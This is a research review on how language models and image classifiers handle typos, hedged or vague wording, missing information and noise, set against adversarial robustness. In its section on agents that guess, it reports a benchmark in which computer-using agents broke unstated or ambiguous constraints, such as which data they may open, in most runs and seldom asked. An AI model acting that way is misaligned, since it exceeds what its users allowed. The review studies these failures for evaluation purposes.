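Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, studied errors that French speakers often make. They dropped apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), dropped accents ("ecole" for "école") or replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on a French keyboard. Each of their 4,200 questions comes in three versions: the original, a lightly edited one, and one that adds further edits to the light ones. The most heavily edited version has typos in only about 10% of the words. Yu and colleagues did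 not alter numbers, and they rejected typos that would produce another common French word.

These milder edits reduced accuracy only slightly. The heavier version lowered the accuracy of six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models by 0.63 to 1.79 points. Typos lowered accuracy the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. The difference from Brittlebench is probably due largely to the amount of editing, since a model that copes with one misspelt word in ten may still fail when half the words are candidates for errors.

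A model should also become less certain when its input gets worse. In the French study, the predicted probabilities got worse for all six models as the edits increased. When Qwen3-14B gave its chosen answer a probability of 40–50%, it was right 51% of the time on original questions but only 34% on heavily edited ones. This effect was limited to that confidence range, and the model's overall calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, hardly changed.

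### Changed answers hidden by averages

An edit can break a right answer, but it can also repair a wrong one by accident. If $b$ of $n$ answers break and $r$ are repaired, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{r-b}{n}, \qquad \text{share of answers affected} = \frac{r+b}{n}.$$

Breaks and repairs cancel in the average but add up for users, each of whom sees only the answer to their own wording.

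Tran gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. Replacing words with ones that people often confuse with them, such as "of" with "off", lowered accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, or about ten questions, but around fifty answers changed for each model. If all fifty changed between right and wrong, about thirty became wrong and twenty became right.

Some wrong answers followed trivial changes to the question. The typo in "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" changed one answer from wind to snow. Doubling some of the spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?" changed another from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Tran chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. The different answers are unlikely to be due to chance because the test compares the probabilities of the listed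 answers rather than drawing one at random.

Yu and colleagues sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly by the margin between its two most probable answers. Edits to the prompt most often made the answer wrong in the quarter of questions with the smallest margins, and much less often where the margin was large. A tester can use the margin to find fragile answers before making any edits.

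### Scale, reasoning and repair

Prompt edits often affect larger models less, but not always. In the French study, the largest model in each of the two families lost the least accuracy under the heavier edits, but its probabilities were not consistently less damaged. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, heavy typos changed 16.0% of answers for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% for one with 9 billion, though these models differ in more than size. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small open models on several benchmarks, found no clear link between size and robustness.

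Typing errors in Korean can reduce a larger model's accuracy more than a smaller one's. Korean letters combine into syllable blocks, so a single wrong key can produce a different valid syllable or break the block apart. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) made such errors in up to 25% of the syllables in exam questions. When they swapped letters within syllables, a model with 7.8 billion parameters lost more accuracy than a 2.4-billion-parameter model from the same family. Comparing losses in points can make a weak model look more robust than it is, because it has fewer correct answers to lose.

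Human intuition is a poor guide to which errors harm language models. Deleting the spaces between Korean words makes a text hard for people to read, but it hardly affected the models. Japanese typing software converts sounds into characters and sometimes picks a different word that sounds the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) found that such mistakes lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average, while replacing characters lowered them substantially.

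*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, the newest leading model in these studies, on four benchmarks with one wrong letter in 10% of the words. The model's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with high reasoning effort. The test used only a small subset of the questions, so the difference between the two modes is uncertain. In the Brittlebench study, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

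Some of the loss of accuracy that Zhu and colleagues measured arose because their edits could change the numbers in the mathematics problems. Swapping two digits, for example, turns 48 into 84. A model that correctly solves the altered problem gets no credit, and it cannot recover the original number by reasoning. In a sample of problems that open-weight models had solved before the edit, 77% of the answers became wrong when the edit changed a number. When the edit did not change a number, 33% still became wrong, so part of the loss does reflect a weakness in the models.

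Zhu and colleagues attribute that weakness mainly to broken tokens. Fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt without breaking any words, had almost no effect. Other results fit this explanation less well. Errors typical of scanned text broke more words than swapped letters did but hardly lowered accuracy. Among prompts of equal length, accuracy was 64.2% with keyboard errors, 66.2% with harmless extra words and 68.2% with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues conclude that broken words do harm only when the resulting fragments are unfamiliar to the model.

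Correcting the text before it reaches the model can help, but it can also introduce new errors. In the French study, a spelling and grammar checker recovered 0.21 to 0.92 points on the more heavily edited questions, though it had an advantage because Yu and colleagues accepted only corrections that reversed the kinds of error they had introduced. Zhu and colleagues found that a general spelling checker helped with keyboard errors but made matters worse when letters were swapped. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to repair its own prompts, its accuracy on yes/no questions about a passage fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. Lee and Lee saw similar damage from a Korean grammar corrector, which turned a question about "accounting information" into one about "information".

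Detecting a damaged input is easier than repairing it. Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values, and it recognized kinds of typo it had not seen in training. It averaged between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They use it to switch on step-by-step reasoning only for suspicious inputs, which keeps much of the gain in accuracy with less computation. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that language models partly repair corrupted text internally. They also predicted from the first layers' values whether the answer would be wrong, scoring 0.78 on the same scale. An assistant with such a detector could ask the user to check the message instead of guessing. It would still miss many mistyped numbers, such as 84 for 48, because the wrong number looks as normal as the right one.

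## Hedged, vague and incomplete descriptions

The sentence "I think I've had a bit of a fever for a few days" contains no typing errors, but it leaves open whether the speaker has a fever, how high it is and how long it has lasted. A typing error should not change the model's answer, but with an imprecise description the tester first has to decide whether the answer should change, which depends on the kind of imprecision.

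"I think" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a statement. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973, much as Zadeh had, that membership in a category is a matter of degree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites his remark that hedges can make things "fuzzier" or "less fuzzy". A model should be less confident when a hedge is about the evidence, as in "the scan shows a possible fracture", and in a borderline case this can change its advice. It should ignore a hedge that is only a habit of speech, as in "I was sort of wondering whether to see a doctor".

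The vague quantity "a few days" stands for a range, so it should be treated like a blood pressure of "about 140". If the advice would differ within that range, the model's output should include a question about the number of days or a statement that the answer depends on it.

A speaker may also leave out facts, such as their age or temperature. A missing fact matters only if it could change the answer, and then the model should ask for it. An underspecified request leaves out something about the task itself, such as what the user wants. If a user tells an assistant to "tidy up the sales file", nothing in the file shows whether to sort it, shorten it or correct it. The assistant should ask or, if a mistake would be easy to undo, state an assumption and carry on.

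### Hedged symptoms and medical advice

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models and physicians the same test of how a patient's tone affects medical advice. The study took 1,954 cases from four sources, including posts on a Reddit medical forum and messages from cancer patients. GPT-4o rewrote the cases in up to four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more colourful ("really", "very") or making the tone more uncertain ("maybe", "a bit"). The originals and rewrites together made 6,232 scenarios. Only the forum posts and cancer messages, which are in the patient's voice, have the two tone rewrites.

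Each scenario calls for three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they need a test, a referral or another medical resource. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations covering 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each version, and none of them saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer for the original case counted as correct for all its versions. Five language models answered each scenario three times, and again the majority answer counted.

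On unaltered cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. The physicians had a slight advantage, because each one's own vote helped to decide the correct answer. Colourful tone then cost GPT-4o 10.11 points. (That loss appears to start from its score on the forum posts and cancer messages, which was about 90%.)

The next table gives the results for uncertain tone, averaged over the three decisions. The last two columns give the change in percentage points for only those cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite.

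| | Forum posts, before and after | Cancer messages, before and after | Same advice, uncertain tone | Same advice, all four rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% → 85.2% | 89.9% → 88.6% | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 81.6% | 90.8% → 81.6% | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% → 78.8% | 91.4% → 87.7% | −5.9 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% → 72.5% | 89.1% → 70.2% | −16.2 | −13.0 |
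| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% → 61.4% | 83.3% → 65.5% | −13.4 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% → 67.9% | 85.6% → 88.9% | +1.3 | −1.3 |

Adding a few hedging words lowered GPT-4o's score by 8 to 9 points and the physicians' by 1 to 3. MedGemma's score barely changed, but it had less room to fall. It was 74.2% on the unaltered cases, below the roughly 84% that would come from always giving the most common answer.

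When patients sounded less sure, the models sometimes recommended too much care and sometimes too little, judged against the physicians' recommendations. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. All five models advised against tests for the original message but recommended them for the more tentative version, while the physicians saw no need for tests in either. Another patient had found it painful to swallow for a week. The physicians recommended a visit and tests for both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations when the message was more tentative.

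A user's tone can also affect how much a model explains. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Jackson and colleagues that language models are less likely to explain probabilities to users who sound anxious.

### Whether tone is evidence

One objection is that tone can carry clinical information. A doctor who hears "maybe" learns something about how reliable the account is. Changing the tone can also easily change the content, as it did in the stomach case. The patient originally blamed the spicy lunch and wrote "that's probably why", but in the rewrite the lunch only "could be contributing". That weakens the harmless explanation, which makes a medical test slightly easier to justify.

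Gourabathina and colleagues respond by looking only at cases where the physicians' majority advice did not change. The models still lost accuracy on these cases. For example, GPT-4o's score on whether the patient needed a visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the tone was uncertain. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to more than clinical content.

The physicians' +0.8 is much less informative, because it only includes cases where physicians gave stable advice, which guarantees that they will look stable. Choosing the cases where GPT-4o was stable would favour GPT-4o in the same way. The unfiltered scores allow a fairer comparison. If anything, they overstate the physicians' losses, because the physicians who read the rewrites had no vote on the correct answer.

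The filter also shows that under uncertain tone, the physicians' majority view changed in 9% to 23% of cases, depending on the decision. Much of this change is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors rather than a sign that they treat tone as evidence. Different physicians read the two versions, and the gender rewrites changed the majority view about as often, although Gourabathina and colleagues had excluded cases in which gender was medically relevant.

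A yes-or-no decision can also miss a legitimate effect of tone, because a physician may become less sure and still advise a visit. Asking physicians and models for their confidence as well would reveal that change. The hedges came from GPT-4o rather than from hesitant patients. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

### Hedges that disappear in summaries

A model can also remove a doctor's deliberate hedge. If a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia" and the summary reads "pneumonia", the next doctor may start treatment instead of ordering another scan. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,200 hospital documents, including discharge notes and radiology and pathology reports. A rule-based program picked out 9,184 medical findings, along with the words that indicate how certain each one is, and sorted the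 findings into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and something to check for.

Three models summarised the documents for another clinician and rewrote them in plain language for patients. They did each task twice, once with an added instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain. Without that instruction, only 33% to 55% of the findings appeared in the new text. The table covers the findings that did appear. "Kept" means the level of certainty stayed the same, and "made definite" means the model dropped the qualifying words and stated the finding as a fact.

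| Model and task | Kept | Kept, with instruction | Made definite | Made definite, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain language | 33.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain language | 39.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |
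| gpt-oss-120b, plain language | 37.8% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 34.4% |

The opposite error, making a finding sound less certain, occurred in at most 2.2% of cases. The instruction helped least with the plain-language versions, whose readers are the least able to check a diagnosis against the evidence.

Misinterpreting hedges does not seem to be the main reason the models lose them. Du and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify 500 findings by how certain each one was, and it chose the right level for 78.4%. It was least accurate on "possible", which it had to distinguish from "probable" and "undetermined".

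The figures are less precise than they look. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the program's output and found 82% of it correct, so some of the apparent losses are probably extraction errors. Also, 35% of the findings are firm denials such as "no pneumonia". A model that mishandles one of these makes a serious mistake, but it does not remove an expression of uncertainty.

### Warnings, missing facts and rambling accounts

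A model should be less confident when it lacks information it needs. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence score. Each question came in four versions, one without a warning and three with increasingly strong warnings. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest was that the information might not be enough to diagnose with certainty.

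According to the paper's abstract, accuracy falls as uncertainty rises, but the results table shows hardly any change. GPT-5 scored 82.8% without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one, and the largest fall for any model was 2.4 points. Average confidence fell by only 1 to 4 points.

The warnings were false because the questions were complete. The models answered about as well as before, so they had no reason to become much less confident, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the small fall in confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty. GPT-5's confidence was already slightly below its accuracy. Mistral-7B showed a clearer fault without any warning, reporting an average confidence of 98.7% while getting half the questions wrong. The warnings even helped GPT-4o-mini, whose share of questions answered wrongly with high confidence fell from 24.8% to 16.2%.

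A second test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that as the right choice. GPT-4o chose it most often, in 38.2% of cases, compared with 19.2% for GPT-5 and 15.6% for LLaMA-3. This test also left all the patient information in the question, so the new option was false. A model able to work out the original answer could detect that it was missing, but "None of these" would have been a fairer option. The confidence scores are easier to interpret. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69% when the correct answer was removed, while LLaMA-3's rose from 91% to about 97%.

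In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on exam-style cases, removing one type of information at a time, such as the patient's history or laboratory results. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, removing the physical examination or the laboratory results lowered accuracy most. On a harder set of cases, removing the patient's account of the illness lowered it most.

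A case without its laboratory results may fit several diagnoses, so lower accuracy is not in itself a fault. The models had to choose one of the listed answers, so the test shows which facts they depend on. To test whether a model detects that a result is missing, the tester would have to let the model request it.

Lim and colleagues also added a wrong opinion to each case. In one version, other physicians had "ruled out" the correct answer; in the other, they thought it "might not be" correct. The firm version misled the models more. A hedged opinion is weaker evidence, so it should have less influence, although an ideal model would have rejected both opinions.

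Patients may also bury the relevant facts in a long story. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 3,600 sets of three patient accounts. Each set describes the same symptoms clearly, with some noise and with heavy noise. The noisiest accounts run to between 150 and 390 words and contain digressions, forgotten threads and uncertain dates. The researchers trained three small language models to make a diagnosis, using clear accounts only, and then tested them on all three kinds:

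| Noise in the account | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Medium | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Heavy | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

Some of this noise changes the evidence for the diagnosis. In the published example the diagnosis is psoriasis, but the noisiest version adds hives, pollen and a new cat, which suggest an allergy. A doctor might also hesitate over that account, but no doctors took the test for comparison. The three models are also much older and smaller than current chat assistants, so their scores are weak evidence of how an assistant would perform.

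### Vague quantities

Testing a model on "a few" or "several" requires knowing which numbers the word covers. *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of such words in relation to images, reviews evidence that people use them differently depending on how many objects there are, what the objects are for and how they are grouped. Small differences in wording also matter, since "a few people were at the party" draws attention to those who came, while "few people were at the party" draws attention to those who stayed away.

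One earlier test avoided the problem by defining "few" as less than 17% of the objects. A fixed limit makes answers easy to mark, but it also makes a vague word precise, so that 16 people out of 100 are "few" and 17 are not.

The tester could instead ask people which durations they would describe as "a few days". If 80 out of 100 accept the phrase for four days and 30 accept it for six, the tester can treat "a few days" as a fuzzy number with membership degrees of 0.8 at four days and 0.3 at six. These degrees describe how people use the phrase, not how likely a particular patient is to have been ill for six days.

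*VAQUUM* also describes an earlier comparison in which no model's answers correlated with the spread of people's answers. The researchers suspected that the models were poor at counting. If so, the result reflects the models' counting ability more than their handling of vague words, and a better test would first check that the model can count the objects.

Hedges are also hard to turn into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people differ widely in how much doubt they read into a hedge, and suggests representing each hedge by a distribution instead of an average. A test that requires "probably" to mean exactly 70% would count many reasonable readings as errors.

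### Questions with something left out

Many standard test questions are underspecified by accident. The title question of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) doesn't specify the championship or the year. An automatic classifier labelled about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, as underspecified, and more than 50% of those in FRAMES, a newer benchmark. Models did worse on these questions but improved when the researchers filled in the missing details without changing the expected answer, so some of the errors in such benchmarks come from the questions.

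Real users leave out even more. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions about pictures from Korean online communities and wrote an explicit version of each. They tested 45 models, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered fewer than half of the original questions correctly. The explicit versions raised scores by 8 to 22 points, and smaller models gained the most. Models with web search still did worse on the original questions than models without it did on the explicit ones. In both studies, a rewrite could give away part of the answer, which would exaggerate the gain.

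Models rarely mention that a question is missing information. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers to questions that did not identify the person or thing they were about, and found that 52.0% of the answers were wrong. A search for set phrases found only 27 answers, or 5.7%, that stated an assumption or noted the missing context. Wrong answers to these questions contained hedges 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for fully specified questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A user could not have told from the wording which answers were guesses. The 471 answers exclude responses that asked for clarification, so they don't show how often models ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) concludes that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

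### Agents that guess

A wrong guess wastes more time when the model is a deep research agent, which searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at how three junior researchers had reworded their questions to such an agent after a disappointing report. In 176 cases, the final question contained something that the first had lacked, most often a limit on the scope, such as a period or place (45%), followed by a technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

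Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three benchmarks and tested three agents. The agents' reports met the original needs less well, especially when the scope or a technical term was missing. The citations supported the text about as well as before, so a user who checked only the sources would not have noticed the decline. Fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found, which suggests that the agents filled the gaps from their training.

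The agents most often showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went on. Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than the others in three of the four conditions. This may be because the agents noticed only the larger gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm.

Other agents carry out tasks on a computer, where a wrong guess can do damage. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 such tasks. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may not open) are either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, and four harnesses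 (the programs that manage a model's instructions and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the constraints.

Nobody answered the agents' questions during the test. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task:

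$$\text{estimated result} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F.$$

$C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the agent's success rate on the complete version. The estimate assumes that the user's reply would have restored all the missing information.

| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
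|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents often stopped when the task description left out the goal. Some were right to stop and ask, but an agent waiting for a reply counts as not having finished. Answering their questions would have nearly tripled the success rate, but it would still have been less than half the rate for fully described tasks, largely because many agents guessed without asking.

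When the constraints were left out of the instructions, the agents finished as many tasks as before but broke the unstated rules in almost every run. A success rate of zero is a harsh score for agents that had never seen the rules, though an agent might be expected to avoid some actions, such as opening a file of passwords, without being told. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because its instructions did mention restrictions. The agents still broke them more than half the time.

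The agents rarely asked about missing constraints. No run succeeded without those constraints, and runs with complete task descriptions succeeded about three-quarters of the time, so an estimated gain of 3.2 percentage points in the success rate means that the agents asked in roughly 4% of runs. An agent that doesn't know about a restriction has little reason to ask about it, so Huang and colleagues advise users to state early what the agent may do and which data it may use.

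How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. Agents using the same models asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three, averaged over the six incomplete versions. A model's result in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

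## How imprecision tests differ from adversarial tests

An adversarial test looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a model fail. Tests with imprecise inputs instead estimate how often the model fails, or work out every output that the input allows. The same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so it matters which quantity a tester reports.

### Four measures of one model

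Suppose a model $f$ receives an input $x$ with a change $\delta$ added, and $L$ is its loss. Testers commonly report one of four quantities:

$$r = \min_{x+\delta \text{ fails}} \|\delta\|, \qquad p = P(x+\delta \text{ fails}), \qquad \bar{L} = \mathbb{E}[L(x+\delta)], \qquad \Big[\min_{B} f,\; \max_{B} f\Big].$$

The table gives all four for the two-sensor alarm with its threshold at 1.5. The failure rate and the average loss assume that the readings are independent and uniformly distributed between 1 and 3. The correct score is 0, so the score can serve as the loss.

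| Measure | What the tester must supply | Result for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial radius $r$ | A way to measure the size of a change | 0.75 |
| Failure rate $p$ | A probability distribution | 6.25% |
| Average loss $\bar{L}$ | A distribution and a loss | 0.67 |
| Output bounds | A set $B$ of possible inputs | 0 to 2 |

The radius does not determine the failure rate. The radius is 0.75 for every distribution of sensor values, but the failure rate was 0.15% for one plausible distribution and 50% for another. If each sensor's values are uniformly distributed and the dependence between sensors is unknown, the failure rate could be anything from 0 to 50%.

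Ranking two models by radius can even put them in the wrong order. For example, a second alarm that sounds whenever either reading is at least 0.8 away from 2 has a radius of 0.8, so an adversarial test would rate it as slightly more robust than the first. With independent uniform readings, however, it sounds $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the time, almost six times as often as the first. One bad reading is enough to trigger it, whereas the first alarm needs two readings that are far off in opposite directions. The second alarm would also have the lower possibility of failure, since with equal triangular readings that possibility depends only on the radius.

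The average loss is not enough either. If the two readings always differed by exactly 1.4, the average score would more than double, but the alarm would never sound.

A low average loss does limit the failure rate, though. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) proves an upper bound on the failure rate that simplifies to the average loss divided by the smallest loss of any failing input. For the alarm, this bound is 0.67/1.5, or 44%, far above the actual 6.25%. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. When the answer is wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 under noise therefore means a failure rate of at most about 10%.

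### From an error rate to a distance

For one simple shape of boundary, a failure rate under noise fixes the distance to the nearest failure exactly. Suppose a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones at distance $d$ from an input, and the tester adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. In any single direction, that part is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the noise crosses the boundary with probability

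$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point.

The formula can be checked on the alarm, which has two flat boundaries, each at a straight-line distance of $1.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.06$ from the nominal reading. The radius of 0.75 is smaller because it counts only the larger of the two changes. With $\sigma = 1/3$, the formula gives about 0.07% for each boundary and 0.15% for both, which matches the earlier figure.

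If the error rate is 1%, the boundary is 2.33σ away, however many values the input has. The typical length of the noise, however, is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values. This is 1.4σ for two sensors and 388σ for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. The noise in the photograph is therefore about 167 times as long as the distance to the boundary, but nearly all of it is in directions that don't affect the answer. An attacker who knows the right direction can cause an error with a change 167 times shorter, which may be too small to see.

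Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derives the same $\sqrt{n}$ ratio for boundaries that are roughly flat near the input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) adds a case between noise and attack, in which an attacker can use only $m$ randomly chosen directions. To do harm, a change must then be about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as the shortest harmful change in any direction. If $m$ is 1% of $n$, this factor is ten, so a disturbance can be mostly random and still do harm.

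### Whether the two kinds of failure share a cause

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors in noise come from the same region of misclassified inputs near the original input. An attack measures the distance to that region, while a noise test measures what fraction of noisy inputs fall inside it. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the noise level at which each image was misclassified 1% of the time, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those expected if the region's boundary were flat.

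The formula also explains a result that seems to contradict the earlier results. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network kept 97.64% of its correct answers when each colour value was changed at random by up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

A single flat boundary could produce both figures. Noise of this size has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Even if it changed the answer for an image only once in a billion tries, the boundary would be six standard deviations away, or 0.10. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by 0.03 can move the image as far as 1.66.

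The argument weakens when the boundary is not flat. A thin region of misclassified inputs can come very close to an image and still be too narrow for random noise to hit. Ford and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a panda, and the network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.25, and an attack targeting the poodle label succeeded at 0.19. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, and the rate of poodle errors did not indicate that an error was this close.

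One version of the claim holds for boundaries of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate $p$ is below 50%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. This bound does not apply to the clean image, which can be far from any error even when its noisy copies are close to one.

Training can also affect the two kinds of test differently. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but did no better on noisy images. The formula doesn't cover fog or a loss of contrast, because these change all the pixels together rather than independently. At the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one.

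### Common image corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It became the standard test of everyday image damage and applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five strengths. They found that robustness to these corruptions, relative to accuracy on clean images, barely improved from AlexNet to the later ResNet networks. They also found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still made models considerably more robust to common disturbances.

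Ford and colleagues saw a similar benefit on the CIFAR version of the benchmark. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both raised the overall score, even though they reduced performance on fog and contrast. The choice of corruptions partly explains the higher score. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or covered areas. Almost half of the benchmark therefore consists of corruptions that these training methods handle well.

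The file format of test images can change a model's measured accuracy. In Ford and colleagues' tests, one network was 57% accurate on images with the strongest noise, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published copies, which had also gone through JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference, and no attacker chose the compression to fool the network.

ImageNet-C is no longer a good test of unexpected damage because models trained on images from the web have already seen plenty of blur and compression, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAION-C*. They made six stranger distortions, including pictures rebuilt as mosaics or covered with stickers, and sorted the images into 16 broad categories. One large model scored 99.8% on the clean images, 88.2% when the brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern and 24.6% with stickers. Training on the distortions raised the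 sticker score to 67.4%, so the stickers had left some useful information visible.

The best of the 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people who took the same test in a laboratory. But models and people tended to fail on different images. Their agreement on which images they got wrong ranged from 0 (chance level) to 0.4, where 1 means identical mistakes. A model with human-level accuracy can therefore still fail on images that people find easy.

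Larger models and models trained on more data are more robust to many kinds of damage. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on random disturbances, geometric masks, ImageNet-C and other changes. Despite the paper's title, these tests do not use a model's gradients to search for its worst case. The share of correct answers lost was on average 13.4 percentage points lower for models with ten times as many parameters, and 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger models also tended to be trained on more data.

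*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression or a change in brightness, altered these numbers enough that the paper calls the models generally non-robust. The edits also lowered accuracy in programs that used the numbers. The results differ from those for LAION-C partly because the study measured changes in the numbers, which can shift noticeably before a classifier changes its answer.

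### When robustness carries over

PRBench compares training methods on both kinds of test. Its noise score includes only images that the network classified correctly before the noise was added, so a network that gets many clean images wrong can still score highly. Multiplying the score by the clean accuracy roughly estimates accuracy over all images, ignoring the few wrong answers that noise happens to correct. The table gives this estimate for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

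| Training | Clean images | Under AutoAttack | Noise score, ±0.03 | All images, ±0.03 | All images, ±0.08 | All images, ±0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

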